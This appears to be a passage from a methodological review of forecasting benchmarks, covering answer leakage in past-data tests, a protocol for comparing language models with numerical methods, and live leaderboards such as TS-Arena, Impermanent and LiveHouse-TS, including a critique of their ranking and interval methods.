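Most of the 10% in the first row is information that was already public or errors by the language model that checked the pages. The Brier score of 0.080 from Exa's later results is far better than even the market price's score on the full set of questions (0.176).

Search without leaked information still helped, although no language model beat the market. Over the full set, Gemini's score improved from 0.300 without any documents to 0.218 with Tavily's recorded pages. In contrast, El Lahib and colleagues found that leak-free pages made no difference to an older model.

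The choice of search service affected scores more than the choice of model. Gemini scored 0.212 with one service and 0.255 with another, a difference of 0.043, while the four main models differed by only 0.027 when they had the same pages. If each model uses its own search tool, a ranking may therefore reflect the tools. Giving every model the same recorded pages suits a comparison of how well models use evidence. A comparison of complete systems should let each system run its own searches while the question is open.

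### Questions that give away their own answers

A test can leak answers even when a model can't search the web and hasn't memorized the outcome. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a 2021 question about whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, which she would have reached in 2026. If researchers in 2025 test models only on questions that already have an answer, the answer must be no, because a yes would not yet be possible. A model with information about how the questions were selected can therefore answer correctly without forecasting.

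They found this flaw in at least 3.8% of questions in one widely used dataset and at least 10% in another. Questions written from news reports after the event have a related problem, because news covers what happened more than what didn't. On one such dataset, simple classifiers reached over 80% accuracy by using patterns in the questions. One question was whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular street in Detroit, which nobody would have asked beforehand.

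Paleka and colleagues recommend keeping only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by the test date. The equivalent for numerical series is to choose them before the test period. If a benchmark keeps only companies that still report revenue at the end of that period, it leaves out those that closed, and a forecaster can safely assume that no company's revenue will fall to zero.

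### A protocol for comparing language models with numerical methods

A few additional runs can separate most of these advantages.

1. Every method gets the same past values at the same origins. The organiser also decides whether the language model sees dates and the name of the series, since the calendar alone made a large difference on TimesX.
2. Each language model runs once with the text and once without it.
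3. Someone who does not know the outcomes turns the text into covariates for the numerical methods. A holiday or closure becomes a column of zeros and ones, and a weather forecast becomes a column of temperatures. Some text cannot be converted this way, and any lead that remains may come from reading it.
4. The organiser reports results separately for periods before and after each language model's cutoff, with numerical models as the control.

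If the systems may use search, the organiser also has to record the documents available at the forecast origin. Here are some invented average errors from such a test.

| Run | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Language model, numbers only | 9 | 11 |
| Language model, numbers and text | 6 | 8 |
| Numerical model, numbers only | 10 | 10 |
| Numerical model, numbers and covariates from the text | 7 | 7 |

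A study that compared only the language model with text and the numerical model without covariates, on data from before the training cutoff, would report errors of 6 and 10, making the language model's error 40% lower. On data from after the cutoff, the language model's error rises to 8 while the numerical model's stays at 10, so half of the lead depended on what the language model had learned in training. The other half disappears when the numerical model gets the content of the text as covariates, because its error falls to 7, one point below the language model's.

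## Forecasts submitted before the outcome exists

In almost every test described so far, the outcomes already existed when the researcher ran the models. Researchers hide later rows, restore old vintages and check lists of training data to try to recreate a past in which nobody knew those outcomes. A live evaluation makes this unnecessary because the forecast origin is the present. Forecasters submit their predictions, and the organiser waits for the outcomes. Repeating this every day produces a rolling-origin evaluation in which the future is unknown at every origin.

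Competitions have long used a weaker protection, the private test set. The organiser publishes the history, withholds the outcomes and scores the entries on them. In the M5 competition of 2020, the hidden outcomes were retail sales from 2016. Entrants already knew what had happened in the roughly four years since, and a model trained on other data from 2016 could have gained from indirect leakage. The M6 competition avoided this by running live in 2022 and 2023. Every four weeks, entrants forecast how 100 stocks and funds would rank by return over the next four weeks. The hubs where Google's revised disease forecaster competed in 2025–26 also collect forecasts before the outcomes occur.

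### One round of TS-Arena

The group that traced the training data of 22 foundation models has since built a permanent live benchmark. Meyer, Kaltenpoth, Albers and colleagues (2026), in *TS-Arena*, describe a platform with 186 energy series from Europe and North America. It groups them into 14 challenges, each with one frequency and horizon, and every challenge starts a new round each day. In one challenge, the series are electricity demand from SMARD, the data platform of the German grid regulator. A round goes as follows:

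1. At 08:00 UTC the platform opens the round and releases the last 1,000 quarter-hourly values of ten series.
2. Participants forecast the next 96 values of each series, which cover one day, and upload them.
3. Registration closes at 08:14, before the platform records the next value. The platform rejects later uploads.
4. Once all the outcomes have arrived, the platform computes each forecast's MASE and updates the ranking.

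The platform also keeps every version of each value, so researchers can later check what a model was given before any revision.

Closing registration before the next time step ensures that forecasts of demand and generation are submitted before the outcome exists, but it may not do so for day-ahead prices. An auction sets those prices the day before delivery, so the price for tomorrow evening can already be public this afternoon. TS-Arena opens its German price rounds at 14:00 and 15:00 UTC, a few hours after the midday auction. The forecasts in these rounds are of unknown prices only if the context runs up to the last published price rather than stopping at the present hour.

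### The results for 2025

To give the leaderboard a history, the team ran the platform over all of 2025, which produced over 5,000 rounds and 3.9 million forecast values. The ranking uses Elo ratings, a system from chess in which a player gains more points for beating a stronger opponent.

| Model | Rounds | Elo rating | Average MASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1,488 | 1289 | 0.732 |
| TiRex | 3,319 | 1270 | 0.682 |
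| Moirai-2 | 1,150 | 1263 | 0.767 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1,902 | 1240 | 0.747 |
| Chronos-Bolt (base) | 5,090 | 1214 | 0.723 |
| Seasonal naive | 5,105 | 922 | 0.975 |

Foundation models take all the top places, although both versions of VisionTS++, also a foundation model, rank below the seasonal naive forecast. The only other competitors are simple rules such as moving averages, so the results can't show whether foundation models beat ARIMA or a regression designed for electricity data.

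The team produced these forecasts after the outcomes were known, by running the models on past data. It included each model only from its release date, so that the model's parameters could not contain the outcomes. The published counts suggest that some models were also included in rounds before their release. Chronos-2 came out on 17 October 2025, which leaves 76 days and at most 1,064 rounds before the end of the year, but the table lists 1,488. About two thirds of the surplus comes from the Finnish series. Moirai-2 has 1,150 rounds where at most 700 were possible. Rounds that the platform has run live since then do not have this problem.

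### Impermanent and LiveHouse-TS

*Impermanent* (Garza, Rosillo and colleagues, 2026) uses a different source of live data, the code-sharing site GitHub. It tracks hourly, daily, weekly and monthly counts of new stars, code uploads, proposed changes and reported issues for the 400 repositories with the most stars. Its comparison includes ARIMA, exponential smoothing, Theta and four foundation models.

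In results up to 12 February 2026, the foundation models were far ahead. TimesFM-2.5's median MASE was 0.61 times that of forecasting zero at every step, and the other three foundation models had ratios of 0.76 to 0.79. The seasonal naive forecast (1.27), Theta (1.52) and ARIMA (3.16) all did worse than forecasting zero. Many of these series stay near zero for long stretches and then jump, which makes zero a strong forecast under absolute error, as it was for intermittent demand in the TimesFM-3 simulations. The monthly series also give each method at most 24 past values, and automatic ARIMA failed on seasonal series of that length in the same simulations.

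These results come from a very short period. The hourly test began on 8 February, so it covers at most four days. Some forecasts were also made after the outcomes. Chronos-2 has to forecast from the first monthly origin, 1 October 2025, although it was released after that date. The pipeline described in the paper runs once a week, while the hourly series have a new origin every day. Unless the forecasting stage runs more often than the rest of the pipeline, most of the 24-hour forecasts will also be made too late to count as live.

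*LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collects 17 public datasets from 11 domains, ranging from second-by-second Bitcoin prices to China's annual GDP. The benchmark records when each model joins and scores it only on tasks issued afterwards. Outside participants run their models on their own computers and receive past values, the frequency and the forecast horizon, but not the dataset's name, which makes it harder to look up related information.

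The first results cover June 2026 and the ten datasets with reliable data. Wen and colleagues report that the live test overturned the rankings of static benchmarks. Moirai-2.0 and Toto-1.0 moved to the top by CRPS, while Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5 fell to the bottom of the foundation models. They conclude that static benchmarks don't capture how well models cope with change, but the figures for hourly Bitcoin prices suggest a simpler explanation.

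| Model | Percentage error | Root mean squared error | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 1.0% | 484 | 0.112 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 1.0% | 485 | 0.136 |
| Moirai-2.0 | 0.8% | 569 | 0.008 |
| Toto-1.0 | 1.1% | 1,162 | 0.010 |

Toto-1.0 has more than twice the root mean squared error of Chronos-2 but less than a tenth of its CRPS. Several other datasets show the same split between two groups of models, so the two groups' CRPS values are probably on different scales. A second ranking in the paper, which compares models only on tasks they share, puts Chronos-2 first on CRPS, ahead of TiRex and Moirai-2.0. That is close to the order on static benchmarks, where Chronos-2 and TiRex also lead, and to the order on TS-Arena. The evidence for a reversal is therefore weak.

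### After the release date, but not in advance

It is easy to confuse testing a model on a period after its release with logging its forecasts before the outcomes exist. Nicolaysen (2026), in *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines*, planned to do both but has so far reported only the post-release test. The study forecasts carbon intensity, the greenhouse gas emissions per kilowatt-hour of electricity, for the next 96 hours in nine price zones of Norway and Sweden. It compares three foundation models with a seasonal ARIMA model and boosted trees from Nicolaysen's earlier software.

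The main test uses 361 daily origins in 2025, whose outcomes may have influenced the models' training. The second test uses 14 origins starting on 16 October 2026, the day after Timestral, the newest model, was released. The table gives average percentage errors.

| Method | 2025 | 16–29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Timestral-209M | 6.21 | 8.01 |
| Timestral-5M | 6.25 | 8.42 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.40 | 8.49 |
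| Boosted trees | 7.35 | 9.22 |
| Seasonal ARIMA | 7.56 | 9.33 |

In 2025 the foundation models led both baselines by 0.95 to 1.35 percentage points, and all the differences were highly significant. After the release date, they led by 0.73 to 1.33 points. Nicolaysen had calculated beforehand that 14 origins could reliably detect only differences of about 3 points or more, and had decided to report anything smaller as "not determined". All six comparisons were below that threshold, although four had p-values below 5%.

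The rule is strict because it bases the expected noise on the 2025 differences between ARIMA and the trees, and the differences in October 2026 may have been much steadier. But the 14 forecasts overlap so heavily that at most four can be chosen without sharing outcomes. That is too few to estimate the noise well, so it is reasonable to be cautious about the small p-values.

The comparison between the two periods is also inconclusive. The largest drop in a foundation model's lead was 0.39 points, for Timestral-5M against ARIMA, and no change passed the threshold Nicolaysen had set for possible leakage. But that drop is 30% of the model's lead in 2025, and it could be due to leakage, a different season or chance.

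Before running any foundation model, Nicolaysen fixed the design and analysis code, with a public timestamp. This prevents a researcher from changing the analysis after seeing the forecasts. Starting the test after the models' release date keeps the outcomes out of their parameters. But Nicolaysen made the October forecasts in November, from data downloaded on 2 November, so the inputs could include revisions that were unavailable in October.

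The inputs may also leak later values, as with the shop's missing December figure. In one zone, more than half the hours in the October period had no value. The software fills the first six hours of a gap by interpolating towards the next recorded value, even if that value comes after the forecast origin. Without the three zones that had gaps, the lead was still 0.98 to 1.66 points, so those zones do not explain it.

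A daily job now logs timestamped forecasts from all the methods and never fills in missed days. It runs a few hours after each midnight origin, so the first few of the 96 forecast hours have already passed. The outcomes for the later hours are still unknown, so those forecasts will be the first in the study that nobody could have adjusted to fit the outcome. Nicolaysen has not yet analysed these forecasts.

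### What live evaluation leaves unequal

A submission deadline limits when forecasters can submit, but not what information they use. TS-Arena releases no covariates. The team left out electricity generation from coal and gas because it depends on weather and demand, which the models would not receive. For the models the team runs itself, this comes close to the strictest standard of fairness. However, an outside participant could add weather forecasts to its own model. These forecasts would be admissible, but the other models would not have them.

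The common context of 1,000 values covers about ten days of quarter-hourly data or six weeks of hourly data. Chronos-2 accepts 8,192 values, so TS-Arena tests it with about an eighth of the history it can accept. The limit doesn't affect models designed for short inputs. It gives every model the same amount of history, but a company choosing a model would have no reason to impose it.

The Nordic study has the opposite imbalance. Its foundation models use the latest 8,192 hours (341 days) as input, while the ARIMA model uses only 45 days and the trees use little more than the last day. The ARIMA model and the trees were also fitted to data that ended a year before the test. Some of the foundation models' lead may therefore come from having more recent history, and logging the forecasts in advance will not change that.

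Tuning can be unequal too. TS-Arena runs its reference models with their developers' recommended settings, while outside participants can adjust their own settings between rounds. A developer could also enter ten versions of a model and advertise the one that did best. Its score would be partly luck, as when a researcher tries many sample splits and reports the best result.

### Comparing models that joined at different times

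On a live leaderboard, models join at different times, so their average errors cover different periods. Suppose model A has an error of 4 in each of two summer rounds and 8 in each of two winter rounds. Model B joins for the winter rounds and has an error of 7 in both. A's average of 6 looks better than B's 7, although B had the lower error in both rounds they shared.

TS-Arena's results for 2025 may show this effect. Chronos-2 has a higher average error (MASE) than Chronos-Bolt but also a higher rating. Meyer, Kaltenpoth and colleagues suggest that larger models fit some series better and others worse, which would give them more wins without a lower average error. The same pattern could arise if the series were harder to forecast in autumn, because Chronos-Bolt competed all year and Chronos-2 joined later.

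The usual solution is to compare each pair of models only on rounds they share. In the 2025 ranking, the model with the lower average MASE in a shared round wins it. LiveHouse-TS gives half a point for the lower squared error and half for the lower CRPS. With $s_{ijr}$ for the points that model $i$ wins from model $j$ on task $r$, its score against $j$ is

$$W_{ij}=\frac{1}{|D_{ij}|}\sum_{d\in D_{ij}}\frac{1}{|R_{ijd}|}\sum_{r\in R_{ijd}}s_{ijr}$$

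where $D_{ij}$ is the set of datasets they share and $R_{ijd}$ the set of shared tasks from dataset $d$. Averaging within each dataset first keeps a series with new tasks every hour from outweighing one with new tasks every week.

Wen and colleagues count a pair of models only if the two share at least 30 tasks from five datasets over seven days. They leave out other pairs instead of counting them as ties. A model's overall score is its average over all opponents that meet this condition, so a model that scores 0.62, 0.55 and 0.58 against three opponents gets 0.583. A model needs at least three valid opponents to get a rank.

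This makes each pair's comparison fair for the period they share, but it can't show how a model that joined in November would have done in July. The overall scores still mix periods, because an older model's average includes results against other old models from before the newcomer arrived. TS-Arena now ranks a model only after four weeks of results, and only if it has complete forecasts for at least half the tasks since it joined. Four weeks is enough to average out a few lucky days, but it covers only part of one season.

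### What TS-Arena's intervals measure

The Elo ratings for 2025 come with 95% intervals, which the team presents as a guard against reading too much into short-term success. Each comparison changes a model's rating according to

$$R_i^{\text{new}}=R_i+K\,(S_{ij}-E_{ij}),\qquad E_{ij}=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

with $S_{ij}$ equal to 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, $E_{ij}$ the result expected from the current ratings, and $K$ a fixed step size.

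The final rating depends on the order of the results. Suppose two models start at 1000, $K$ is 32, and each wins once. If A wins first, it rises to 1016 and is then expected to win again, so its loss drops it to 998.5. If A loses first, it ends at 1001.5. To measure this effect, the team shuffled the rounds 500 times, recalculated all the ratings each time, and used the middle 95% of those ratings as the interval.

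Every shuffle contains the same wins and losses, so the procedure does not account for how results might have differed in other rounds. A plain win rate does not depend on order, so applying the procedure to it would have given every model an interval of zero width, even a model with only three rounds.

The widths of the published intervals do not reflect the amount of evidence behind them. Moirai-2's interval is 183 points wide after 1,150 rounds, and Chronos-Bolt's is 182 points wide after 5,090. If the intervals measured sampling error and the rounds were independent, Chronos-Bolt's should be less than half as wide as Moirai-2's.

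The intervals reflect slightly more than the order of the results. Each result moves the rating by a limited step, so the last results in a shuffled sequence have the most influence, and these differ between shuffles. A model with erratic results therefore tends to have a wider interval. But this width depends on the step size $K$, which the organiser chooses, and collecting more rounds does not reliably reduce it.

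Resampling whole weeks with replacement and recalculating the difference between two models each time would give a better interval. Resampling single rounds would make the interval too narrow, because the 14 rounds in a day share the same weather and the three-day forecasts overlap. TS-Arena has since replaced Elo with a score based on the ratio of two models' errors on each series. This removes the dependence on order if the platform simply averages the ratios. The new score also has a 95% interval, but it is unclear from the site's description what variation the interval covers.

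### Slow feedback, few domains and one period

The main practical objection to live evaluation is that it is slow. TS-Arena scores nothing until the whole horizon has passed, so a developer who changes one setting waits days for the first result and weeks for a rank. The delay is much longer for series with few observations a year. LiveHouse-TS lists China's GDP with a horizon of five years, so nobody can fully score a forecast made in 2026 until about 2031.

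Live benchmarks also cover few subjects, because they need public data that arrive quickly. TS-Arena covers only energy, and Impermanent covers only GitHub. LiveHouse-TS has more domains, but many of its datasets come from a single site, such as one river gauge or wave buoy. Companies rarely publish their sales on the day they occur, so a retailer would learn little from any of these leaderboards.

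The results also depend on when they were collected, as in any test that covers few dates. TS-Arena's 3.9 million forecast values all come from one year, and each hour in its three-day rounds counts up to three times. Nobody can rerun the same live test with a new model, because the outcomes are now known.

Defenders of live evaluation reply that it can supplement static benchmarks. A static benchmark can cover many domains and years, and researchers can change one thing at a time and rerun the test the same afternoon. FutureSearch, which tests language-model forecasters, uses past questions for this reason and reports that rankings on them track rankings on live questions. That supports using past data for development, though the result for language models may not hold for numerical models. Researchers can then use a live test to check whether an advantage found on past data persists when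 nobody knows the outcomes.

TS-Arena's *Backtesting Archive* combines the two approaches. Every quarter, the platform publishes the contexts, outcomes and submitted forecasts of past rounds, so a developer can test a new model immediately against forecasts that were made in advance. The rules require the new model's training data to end before the test period. Results from the archive don't count towards the official ranking, because the organisers can't check that the developer followed this rule.
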